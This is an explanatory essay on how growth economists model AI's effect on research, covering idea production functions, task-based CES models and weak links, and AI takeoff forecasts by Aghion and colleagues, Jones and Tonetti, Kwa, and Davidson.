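# How economic growth models represent AI in research: speeding up researchers and replacing them

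## How do economists model research, and what would AI change in it?

Growth economists study why output per person rises over decades. In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) cites conventional estimates that income per head in the United States was about $1,800 in 1850, compared with $33,000 when he wrote. Many economists trace most of that rise to new ideas, from the electric light to the transistor. They model research much as they model any other industry, with inputs (mainly researchers) and an output (better technology). If AI can do some or all of the researchers' work, the inputs change, and economists can use these models to work out what happens to the output.

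Economists have modeled AI's effect on research in two settings. One is the whole economy, where "technology" means everything that lets people produce more from the same resources. The other is AI research, which produces better AI systems that can then help with the next round of research. The results range from growth much like that of the last century to growth that speeds up without limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones derive both outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by changing a few assumptions.

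### The idea production function

Most of this work starts from an equation that Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced. In the notation of a later review, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, it comes to this:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and R is research effort, which combines all the inputs to research into one quantity. In the simplest version, R is the number of researchers. A constant in front sets the units and doesn't affect the argument. Economists call this kind of equation an idea production function.

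The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research progresses when more people work on it at the same time. If λ were 1, twice the researchers would make twice the progress. Jones expects λ to be below 1 because some of the extra researchers will duplicate others' work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, and doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

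The exponent β (beta) describes how the current level of technology affects further progress. Old discoveries help new researchers, who "stand on the shoulders" of earlier ones. But researchers also tend to find the easy things first, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond where each catch makes the next one harder. When β is above 0, a fixed research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth, which is what economists mean by ideas getting harder to find. This can happen even if the shoulders effect is stronger than the fishing effect, because researchers may make more discoveries each year than their predecessors did and still add a smaller percentage to a much larger stock of knowledge.

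Jones put β above 0 to fit the historical record. Several well-known growth models of the early 1990s in effect set β to 0, so a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth, and a growing number would produce ever faster growth. The number of researchers grew a great deal, but growth rates in the industrialised countries did not rise sharply. Computer chips are the clearest later example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that the familiar doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

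For growth to hold steady while β is above 0, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β does. That gives a simple rule:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Trammell and Korinek use a value of about 1/3 for the whole economy, taken from Bloom and colleagues, and derive a value of about 5 for semiconductors. This difference is large enough to change most conclusions about AI.

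Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, so that r is 1/3, and technology starts out growing at 2% a year. At that pace it doubles in about 35 years. By then ideas are harder to find, and a given research effort produces about 35% as much growth as it did at the start. Because λ is only 0.5, making up the loss takes eight times the original effort. Research effort therefore has to grow by 6% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. If effort instead stays flat, the first doubling of technology takes about 61 years and the second another 172, by which time annual growth has fallen to 0.25%.

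With the same numbers, if research effort doubles overnight and then goes back to growing at 6% a year, technology growth jumps from 2% to 2.8% and gradually returns to 2%. Technology ends up 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed. A one-off improvement in research tools would likewise raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. To raise growth permanently, AI has to make research effort grow faster year after year, or change λ or β.

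Growth would also have stayed steady while the number of researchers rose if β were 0 and λ were close to 0, so that extra researchers added almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimates of Bloom and colleagues establish only the ratio of λ to β, so both could be very low or both very high. The difference matters because, if both are very low, there is a maximum rate of progress, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence, and adding many AI researchers would raise growth only to that maximum. But Trammell and Korinek also suggest that a λ estimated from people may be too low for AI, because human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system as well as into more copies.

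Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the function to AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple gauge is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, though they add that a fuller measure would also cover what models can do beyond predicting text. As before, λ reflects duplicated work, now among AI researchers, β reflects how algorithmic improvements get harder to find, and r is the balance between the two.

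### Tasks and weak links

So far R has been a single number. To say what AI does to it, economists break work down into tasks. The economist Joseph Zeira built an influential model of this kind in 1998. In the version that Aghion and colleagues present, people do each task until someone automates it, and from then on a unit of capital (a machine) can do what a unit of labour did. Zeira multiplied the tasks together, which gives

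output = A · K^f · L^(1−f)

where K is capital, L is labour and f is the automated share of tasks, weighted by their importance. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. Long-run growth in output per worker is then the growth rate of A divided by 1−f. If A grows by 1% a year, raising the automated share from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%, and it lifts capital's share of national income from a third to a half as well.

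That prediction has a problem. Automation has gone on for some two centuries, yet for most of the twentieth century both the growth rate and capital's share of income in the United States were fairly stable. Aghion and colleagues respond by relaxing an assumption hidden in the multiplication, namely how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. They use a CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For research, with K machines spread evenly over the automated tasks and L researchers spread evenly over the others, it reads

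R = [f · (K/f)^ρ + (1−f) · (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) through σ = 1/(1−ρ). A CES function averages its inputs, and ρ determines the type of average. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, and AI has raised output in one to 100 while the other is still at 1.

- With ρ = 1, σ is infinite and the result is the ordinary average, 50.5. The tasks are perfect substitutes.
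- With ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the result is 10. This is Zeira's Cobb-Douglas case.
- With ρ = −1, σ is 0.5 and the result is just under 2.
- As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls to 0 and the result is 1, the output of the slower task.

When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Aghion and colleagues make a good argument for treating this as the natural case for research. If σ were above 1, research could continue without researchers, and under fairly general conditions accumulating ordinary machinery would be enough for explosive growth, even with no new automation, but nothing like that appears in the historical record.

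In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and gives computing as an example. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people did in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

The idea goes back to William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones, including many services, take up more of it. This pattern, called Baumol's cost disease, arises because the fast industries' products become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, even while consuming more. Growth then depends, as Aghion and colleagues put it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

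The CES function reproduces the effect. If machines do half of all tasks, σ is 0.5, and there is as much capital as labour, capital earns half of all income. If capital becomes 100 times as plentiful, its share drops to about 1%, because almost all the value now lies in the tasks that only people can do. Continued automation tends to raise capital's share by giving machines more tasks. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but capital's share of income levels off at around a third. So, at least in this model, labour can keep a large role in a highly automated economy, provided that the last tasks are essential.

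### How much can partial automation add?

If machines become infinitely good at a share f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. The researchers who used to cover every task then cover only a share 1−f of them, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as much attention as before. If doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, research effort can rise by at most that factor. Automating half of the tasks at most doubles research effort, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning to show how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run in parallel.

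A little substitution raises the limit considerably. When σ is between 0 and 1, the CES function limits the rise in research effort to a factor of 1/(1−f) raised to the power 1/(1−σ), assuming people did everything at the start. The table shows this maximum.

| Automated share f | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
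| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. When σ is lower, the ceilings in the last column are so high for large values of f that they hardly matter, and the gain depends on how good the machines are. Duplication offsets some of the gain, since research effort enters the growth rate as R^λ. With λ at 0.5, ten times the effort makes progress only about three times as fast.

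Machines already do part of the work in real research. To account for this, Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the 1995 equation) uses shares of spending in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In American and OECD data, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending and everything else for one third. If σ is 0.5 and every machine becomes infinitely productive at its present tasks, progress runs 2.25 times as fast. This estimate is too high if the non-labour third includes telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings that AI cannot replace, however capable it becomes. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the factor falls to 1.44.

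Taking over tasks from people matters far more. In the same setting, infinitely good machines could speed up progress by a factor of 4 if they also took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, and by a factor of 225 if they took over 90%. With no substitution at all, Jones's formula would give factors of 2 and 15. These are initial effects on the speed of progress per dollar spent, before β takes effect. Jones also expects these effects to differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so the automated share could become very high, while much of the work in drug development or particle physics is experiment.

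### Speeding up researchers or replacing them

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) sort existing models of AI in research into two groups, which they loosely describe as models of an early stage and models of a late stage.

In an acceleration model, AI does some research tasks and people remain necessary for the others. Aghion and colleagues' model with a share f below 100% is one example, and Benjamin Jones's is another. AI raises R by making machines better at their tasks and by increasing f, which leaves each researcher with fewer tasks to cover. The human tasks are the weak links, so how much AI can add depends mainly on σ, which measures how easily AI's output can make up for scarce human output.

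In a replacement model, AI can do everything a human researcher does. The size of the research workforce then depends on how many AI researchers the available computing power can run, rather than on the human population. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, so each advance in A also increases R, which leads to further advances. Several models by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might progress, and his co-authors take this form. The key parameter in these models is r. In the simplest case, if r is above 1, each advance enlarges the workforce by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

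Cunningham and Shetty note that, in practice, AI will speed up some people's work while replacing other work. Modeling the two separately is still useful, because human labor is the main bottleneck in models where AI speeds up researchers but is not a bottleneck in models where AI replaces them. An argument that holds in one kind of model may therefore not hold in the other.

Both σ and r matter in models of replacement, but σ has a different meaning there than in models of acceleration, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. In the task models, σ describes how easily one research task, such as writing code, substitutes for another, such as choosing which question to study. In models of AI research, it often describes how easily cognitive labour, whether human or artificial, substitutes for experimental compute, the computing power used to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat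 human labour and experimental compute as separate possible bottlenecks for this reason. AI companies often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments, and even researchers who never tire have to wait for those experiments to finish.

An estimate of σ for one pair therefore cannot be used for the other. Even if AI could do every task that people do in a laboratory, so that substitution between human and machine tasks no longer mattered, it might still lack the compute to test its ideas. If σ between cognitive labour and experimental compute is 0.5, and the two inputs start out equal and carry equal weight, then ten times as much cognitive labour with the same compute raises research effort by a factor of about 1.8. Unlimited cognitive labour would double it.

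## What happens when AI automates part of research and humans do the rest?

Most economic work on partly automated research builds on a 2017 model by Aghion and colleagues. They put the CES function inside the idea production function, so progress depends on how many research tasks machines do, how much machinery there is, and how many people do the rest. Davidson's takeoff model has the same task structure. So do other recent models, but their forecasts range from slightly higher output in 2040 to almost complete automation of AI research by 2032.

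### From tasks to research effort

To isolate the effect on research, Aghion and colleagues assume that people make all ordinary goods and that machines work only in research. Research effort is again a CES function with σ below 1, in which K machines do a share f of the tasks and S scientists do the rest. Collecting the powers of f and of 1−f turns it into a shorter formula with one term for capital and one for labour:

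R = [(B·K)^ρ + (C·S)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where B = f^(−1/(1−σ)) and C = (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

B multiplies the effectiveness of machines, and C multiplies the effectiveness of scientists. As more research tasks are automated (f rises), C goes up and B goes down. Automation makes scientists more effective because they can concentrate on fewer tasks, and it makes machines less effective because the same stock of machines has to cover more tasks.

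If σ = 0.5 and there is one scientist and one machine, with machines doing half of the tasks, B and C are both 4 and research effort is 2. Increasing the number of machines to 100 raises research effort to 3.96. If AI then does 90% of the tasks, C rises to 100 and research effort rises to 55. With only one machine, the same increase in automation would cut research effort from 2 to 1.2, because that machine would have to do 90% of the tasks while the scientist did the other 10%. Further automation helps only if each automated task gets more machines than each human task gets people.

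### Why people become the limit

Because ρ is negative, (B·K)^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of machines grows, and research effort approaches C·S. Adding machines then does almost nothing, and raising research effort much further takes more scientists or more automation. C is therefore the ceiling on the speed-up. At 90% automation, it is 10 when σ is near 0 and 100 when σ is 0.5. The ceiling is higher when σ is 0.5 because plentiful machine output partly makes up for scarce human output. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantities, and the people who used to do those tasks leave research. If σ is 0.5, research effort still rises tenfold. If those people move to the remaining tasks instead, each of these tasks gets ten times as many people, and research effort rises tenfold again. When σ is near 0, extra machine output can't make up for scarce human output, so the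 whole gain comes from moving people.

Getting close to the ceiling can take a great many machines. The table shows research effort when 90% of tasks are automated, relative to one scientist working alone. Each unit of machines does as much of a task as one scientist.

| Machines per scientist | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 93 | 291 |
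| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With ten machines per scientist, σ hardly matters. Automated tasks and human tasks get about the same amount of work, so there is no surplus of machine work to substitute for human work. The disagreement over σ becomes important only when machines far outnumber people, as they do in forecasts of very capable AI.

### One-off and continuing automation

A one-off increase in automation raises growth only temporarily but leaves technology permanently more advanced, like any other one-off improvement in research tools. Suppose the automated share rises permanently from 50% to 75%, with σ at 0.5 and plenty of machines. C rises from 4 to 16, so research effort quadruples. If returns to research are 1/3, the figure for the whole economy, technology ends up 59% above its old path, and growth then returns to its old rate. If σ were exactly 1, however, the increase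 in automation would raise growth permanently, because machinery, which can accumulate without limit, would have a lasting larger role in research.

Automation can also continue year after year. Aghion and colleagues consider the case in which machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, so that f approaches 100% but never gets there. C then grows at a steady rate, g_C = x/(1−σ). They write the idea production function with λ equal to 1 and with φ in place of 1−β, so once machines are plentiful it becomes

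growth rate of A = C·S / A^(1−φ)

For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow at the same rate. That gives

g_A = (g_C + g_S) / (1−φ) = (g_C + g_S) / β

where g_A and g_S are the growth rates of technology and of the number of scientists. In Charles Jones's 1995 model g_C is zero, so long-run growth depends on a growing population of researchers. Here research effort can keep growing with a constant number of scientists, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

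For example, let β be 0.5 and let the number of scientists grow by 1% a year. Without automation, technology grows by 2% a year. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 0.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, C grows by 1% a year and technology growth doubles to 4%. Growth then stays at 4%, so steady automation of this kind makes growth faster but doesn't make it explode.

The formula holds only while the number of machines per scientist grows faster than C. Aghion and colleagues point out that this is true if φ is above 0, which means β below 1. But with λ at 1, the whole-economy estimate of returns to research implies a β of 3. With the same scientists and automation, the formula would then give growth of 0.67% a year. Machinery per person grows in line with technology in this model, so it would also grow by 0.67%. Since C grows by 1%, machines would run short and growth would be lower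 than the formula indicates. This simple version also leaves out how much real research machinery has improved over time.

### What an explosion would take

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of singularity. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a specific date. Infinite output is physically impossible, so it makes more sense to read a Type II result as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

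Fully automating the production of goods is enough to cause a Type I growth explosion. Output then equals A·K, the level of technology times the stock of capital, so machines help produce more machines, and better technology speeds up the process. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, the growth rate keeps rising as long as technology keeps improving.

A Type II explosion can follow from full automation of research. With no scientists left in the equation, new ideas come from machines and existing ideas alone:

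increase in A per year = K · A^φ

Better technology raises output, and people invest some of the extra output in more machines, which produce more technology. This loop makes growth accelerate without limit if φ is above 0. In a simplified version where K rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^φ. With φ at 0.5 and growth starting at 2%, growth reaches 2.8% when technology has doubled and becomes infinite after 100 years.

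When λ is 1, φ above 0 means that returns to research, r, are above 1. Estimates of r are 1/3 for the whole economy, far below that threshold, and 5 for semiconductors, far above it. So even fully automating research might not produce explosive growth across the economy if people still had to make the goods.

When σ is below 1, leaving a fixed share of tasks to people prevents an explosion, however small that share is. When σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. Let a be the automated share of goods production, and suppose, as in Zeira's model, that output is proportional to A. The condition that Aghion and colleagues derive for a Type II explosion then comes to

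f > β · (1−a)

If β is 3 and a third of goods production is automated, f would have to exceed 2, so even full automation of research (f = 1) would not be enough. If 70% of goods production is automated, f would only have to exceed 0.9. Automating goods production matters so much because it determines how quickly the economy can turn new ideas into more machines.

Their last example is a superintelligence that improves its own thinking. Its intelligence could explode without output exploding too, because physical tasks would still be essential. Output would explode only if the AI could also find ways to improve physical work without limit.

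Aghion and colleagues give several reasons for doubting these scenarios, even with complete automation. Good ideas may become scarce faster than AI gets better at finding them. They separate this from the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that a person has to learn before reaching the frontier of a field. AI might escape that burden because it can absorb far more than a person, but this wouldn't increase the number of good ideas left to find. Natural laws could be another limit. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face a thermodynamic limit on their efficiency.

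They also describe how AI could slow innovation. Suppose each innovation takes two steps, and machines do one while people do the other. If AI makes the machine step very fast, new products replace old ones so quickly that nobody earns much from the human step. Firms stop paying for it, and growth tapers off.

Aghion and colleagues did not estimate σ, the automated share or the pace of automation for research. They simulated only the version of their model in which machines make goods, using numbers chosen for illustration. In one simulation, 30-year periods of automation alternate with 30-year pauses, which looks a little like recent American history, but they note that other numbers would give quite different paths. The copy of their 2019 chapter that Charles Jones annotated is the better one to use, because the printed text gives the wrong sign for ρ in one equation, and that sign determines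 whether people are the limiting factor.

### How much automation would a tenfold speed-up take?

The automated share is hard to measure because nobody keeps a complete list of research tasks, so Benjamin Jones uses spending instead. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper, and divides its money to make progress as fast as possible. The ceiling has the same exponent as before, but people's share of research spending replaces 1−f. If people account for two thirds of spending and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2), which gives his figure of 2.25 for infinitely productive machines.

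If machines account for a third of research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.33%. The effect gets weaker as machines improve, because a growing share of the budget goes to the tasks that only people can do.

Giving machines more tasks without making them any better can also speed up research, but only if they are much cheaper than people, so the number of tasks AI can do isn't enough to determine the gain. Suppose machines do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending. Extending machines of the same quality to every task would then make progress 2.25 times as fast. If they instead accounted for half of the spending, full automation would add nothing, because the laboratory would pay just as much for the same work.

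Benjamin Jones then asks what it would take to make research ten times as fast, a target he bases on how much economic growth sped up in the Industrial Revolution. With σ at 0.5, AI would have to take over at least about half of what human researchers now do, however good it was at those tasks. If it took over 60%, research machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, only about 10 times. So once AI is very good at some tasks, taking on more tasks speeds up research much more than improving at the ones it already does.

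The threshold depends heavily on σ. In Jones's formula with infinitely good machines, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 85% of human research tasks if σ is near 0, 53% if σ is 0.5, and 30% if σ is 0.67. People who disagree modestly about σ can therefore disagree about whether a tenfold speed-up is distant or fairly near.

His value of 0.5 is also the weakest point in his numbers. It comes from earlier work on how different people's contributions combine in research. He argues that the same principles apply to machines, which is plausible, but researchers may not combine with machines the way they combine with one another. He also takes wages and the price of machines as given. That is reasonable while AI affects one laboratory, or even all of research, which is only about 3% of the economy, but it is harder to defend if AI is transforming many industries at once and changing what researchers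 could earn elsewhere.

A tenfold speed-up in several fields might not make the economy grow ten times as fast. Jones points out that the economy also has weak links, so the fields where progress is slowest would hold back total growth. Smaller effects would still be large by historical standards. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

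### What past automation implies

Benjamin Jones's main results describe the initial effect of better AI. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit a task model to American economic history, then run it forward to see how automation might proceed over decades. They call the paper very preliminary and warn that the numbers will change.

Unlike Aghion and colleagues, they let machines improve at their tasks. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch barely changes productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than people do. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 6 percentage points a year faster than people's in the American private business sector since 1950.

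Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to automation. They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, productivity growth, which actually averaged 1.2% a year, would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but the other tasks would have limited overall productivity.

To project future growth, they assume that research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so automation spreads through both together. They set σ at 0.5 and returns to research at 1/3, and choose most of the other parameters to match the period from 1950 to 2023. In the simulation, which starts in 2020, growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years. Output per person is 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060.

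Jones and Tonetti run the model with three assumptions about the very long run: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their own tasks. In the other two cases, growth explodes. The three paths are almost the same for the first 75 years, so the model's predictions for most of this century depend little on whether AI eventually does everything.

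An explosion may seem odd when returns to research are only 1/3. It happens because ideas improve machines so much in this model. An increase of 1% in the stock of ideas makes machines about 6% more productive at their tasks, and the extra output then pays for more machines and more research. Jones and Tonetti combine these effects into a single measure of feedback, which comes to 1.40. Anything above 1 leads to an explosion, but the time it takes also depends on how fast the economy is growing to begin with. In a simplified version of the model,

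years until the explosion = 1 / ((feedback − 1) × initial growth rate)

With feedback of 1.40 and initial growth of 1.4% a year, the answer is about 178 years.

They also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at a fixed group of tasks and nothing else changed. If σ is 0.5, infinite productivity at everything software does, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, would raise output by only about 2%. Infinite productivity at cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by 50%. These figures leave out any gain from moving the people who did that work into other jobs.

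The historical estimates rely on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each had become automated. Its answers put the automated share of tasks in private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and humans improve falls from about 6 percentage points a year to 1.2. Freezing automation in 1950 would then have reduced productivity growth by at least 45%.

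For AI, it matters more that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow research to be automated any sooner than the average job. Much of AI research is software work, which AI might take over long before nursing or construction. When Jones and Tonetti add a one-off 25% increase in research productivity, output per person after 20 years is 22% above the old trend instead of 4%.

### A much faster forecast for AI research

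Thomas Kwa looks only at AI research and expects automation to go much faster. He published his forecast in February 2026 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His model has 8 parameters and was meant as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model with 33.

With A now standing for algorithmic efficiency and L for the number of human researchers, his equation is

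growth rate of A = (L/(1−f))^a · compute^z · A^(−β)

The term L/(1−f) is Amdahl's law. Kwa sets σ to 0 and assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that they never delay the research. He treats this as deliberately cautious. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution, with ρ at about −2, which would raise the ceiling at 99% automation from 100 to 1,000.

The automated share, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa guesses that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He also guesses that raising f from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Compute itself grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high as at the start.

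Jones and Tonetti find that machines have taken over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks in a typical year since 1950. To get from the middle of Kwa's range for 2026 to 99% in late 2032, AI would have to take over about 45% of the remaining human tasks in AI research every year. Much of the gap between the two forecasts depends on whether AI research is that much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

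Automation also contributes less to Kwa's growth in research output than the headline suggests. His ranges imply that a, the exponent on labour, is around 0.2. With 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people, but research output rises only 2.5-fold. Three years of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year raises it about 7-fold. The low exponent also makes σ matter less here than in the economists' models. Raising σ from 0 to 0.5 would lift the ceiling at 99% automation from 100 to 10,000, but research output would rise 6.3-fold instead of 2.5-fold. The forecast depends mainly on companies continuing to add computing power very quickly.

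Eli Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, objects to multiplying labour and compute in this equation, because a fixed number of researchers with unlimited compute could then make unlimited progress, which he finds implausible. Kwa replies in the METR note that this may be less implausible than it sounds. He adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he is forecasting, so this choice of equation has little effect on the date he forecasts.

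The date looks too precise, given that it rests on parameters Kwa describes as educated guesses. Most of the simulated paths reach 99% by the early to mid 2030s, and he finds that the date moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish steeply. He argues that measurements of uplift could narrow the range better than METR's time horizons, which track the length of the tasks AI can complete. But when he wrote, there was little good evidence on uplift, and even less on how it rises as AI improves. He picked the S-shaped curve partly because it is the simplest one that runs from 0 to 1.

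Kwa says he doesn't put much weight on the exact year and spent only about 15 hours on the model. He would have liked to test it on data from before 2026, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that the test would have shown almost nothing about how automation speeds up that research.

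## How does Davidson's takeoff model get from partial to full automation?

Kwa's model takes the growth of computing power as given and stops when AI does 99% of AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which is older and larger, also calculates how fast computing power grows, and it continues until AI can do everything. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. His simulations gave a median of about three years. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, programmed the simulation.

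The percentages measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, whether or not companies have adopted it, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year of prioritising them. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. Automating 20% of tasks in this sense would add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

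### One step of the simulation

The simulation repeats the same calculation for each step of simulated time:

1. Investment buys compute. The money spent on the largest training run, multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys, gives the physical compute in that run. Researchers count these operations in FLOP, short for floating-point operations.
2. Physical compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute. Davidson measures this against 2020 algorithms, so if software becomes twice as efficient, each operation counts double.
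3. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. With the default inputs, a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and one of 10^36 is enough for all of them.
4. AI labour joins people and equipment in three CES functions, one for ordinary goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research.
5. The results change the starting point for the next step. A bigger economy can spend more on training and equipment, hardware research makes operations cheaper, and software research makes each operation more useful.

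In the model, the size of the human workforce and the general level of technology follow fixed paths, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account on the model's website. So AI speeds up research on chips and on AI itself, but not research in general, which Aghion and colleagues mainly studied.

Davidson also assumes that spending grows faster once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, which happens when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Human effort then grows by 17% a year instead of 4% in hardware research, and by 25% instead of 20% in software research. Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Companies also devote a rapidly rising share of those chips to the largest training run, until the share reaches a limit. Davidson says this share roughly triples each year, but he also gives its growth rate as 72%, which is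 closer to doubling and fits his totals better.

Faster growth in spending takes years to have its full effect, because progress depends on cumulative research effort. If growth in yearly spending on hardware research rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending still grows by only 5% a year at first, and its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. The number of operations a dollar buys therefore doubles about every three years at first and then faster and faster. AI's contribution multiplies the human one, so if people double the input to hardware research and AI doubles it again, the total quadruples.

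### From speeding up researchers to replacing them

While AI can do only some of the tasks, each CES function works like the partial automation in Aghion and colleagues' model. Davidson sets ρ between tasks at −0.5, which makes σ about 0.67. Automating 75% of the tasks then raises output at least fourfold if AI only matches what people used to produce on each task, and up to 64-fold if AI labour is unlimited. Davidson expects companies to run a great many AI researchers, and he lets the share of the world's computing power used for AI software researchers rise to about 20%.

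Once AI can do every cognitive task in a function, that part of the model becomes a replacement model. The three functions reach this point at different times. Davidson assumes AI research is slightly easier to automate than other work, so AI may already be doing 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. AI could therefore replace AI researchers while it is still only speeding up people in other jobs.

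Davidson's best guess is that when someone first trains an AI that can do everything, there will be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies. By comparison, tens of thousands of people worked on software for the most advanced AI when he wrote. Even before such an AI is trained, developers could use the spare computing power to let a weaker AI think for longer or try many answers. He estimates that this could cut the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including this effect in the model brings full automation forward by about five years.

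Equipment remains a limit even with unlimited AI labour. Davidson's "wild guess" is that automating all cognitive work, with unlimited AI but no extra equipment, would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. (A footnote in the full report gives an increase in output of about fourfold.) In software research, experimental compute takes the place of equipment.

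Davidson focuses on the period before full automation, but he expects superintelligence less than a year after it. Replacing human researchers with AIs would increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold, and the first doubling of software efficiency might take a month or less. He thought it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating even without more hardware, and he studied this question further in later work.

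### What sets the dates and what sets the feedback

The model has many inputs, but five do most of the work in this account.

| Input | Best guess in 2023 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast |
| Gap between 20% and 100% automation | 4 orders of magnitude | Comparisons of AI systems and of brains |
| Returns to hardware research | About 5 | Historical chip prices and research spending |
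| Returns to software research | About 1.25 | Historical efficiency gains and a rough estimate of spending |
| ρ between tasks | −0.5 | Economic evidence of limited relevance |

The first two set the date of each milestone by fixing how much effective compute it needs. The other three control how strongly AI's contribution feeds back into further progress.

Cotra based her forecast partly on the computing done by the human brain and by evolution. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for full automation even with the ideas available in 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. This requirement and the size of the gap are both very uncertain.

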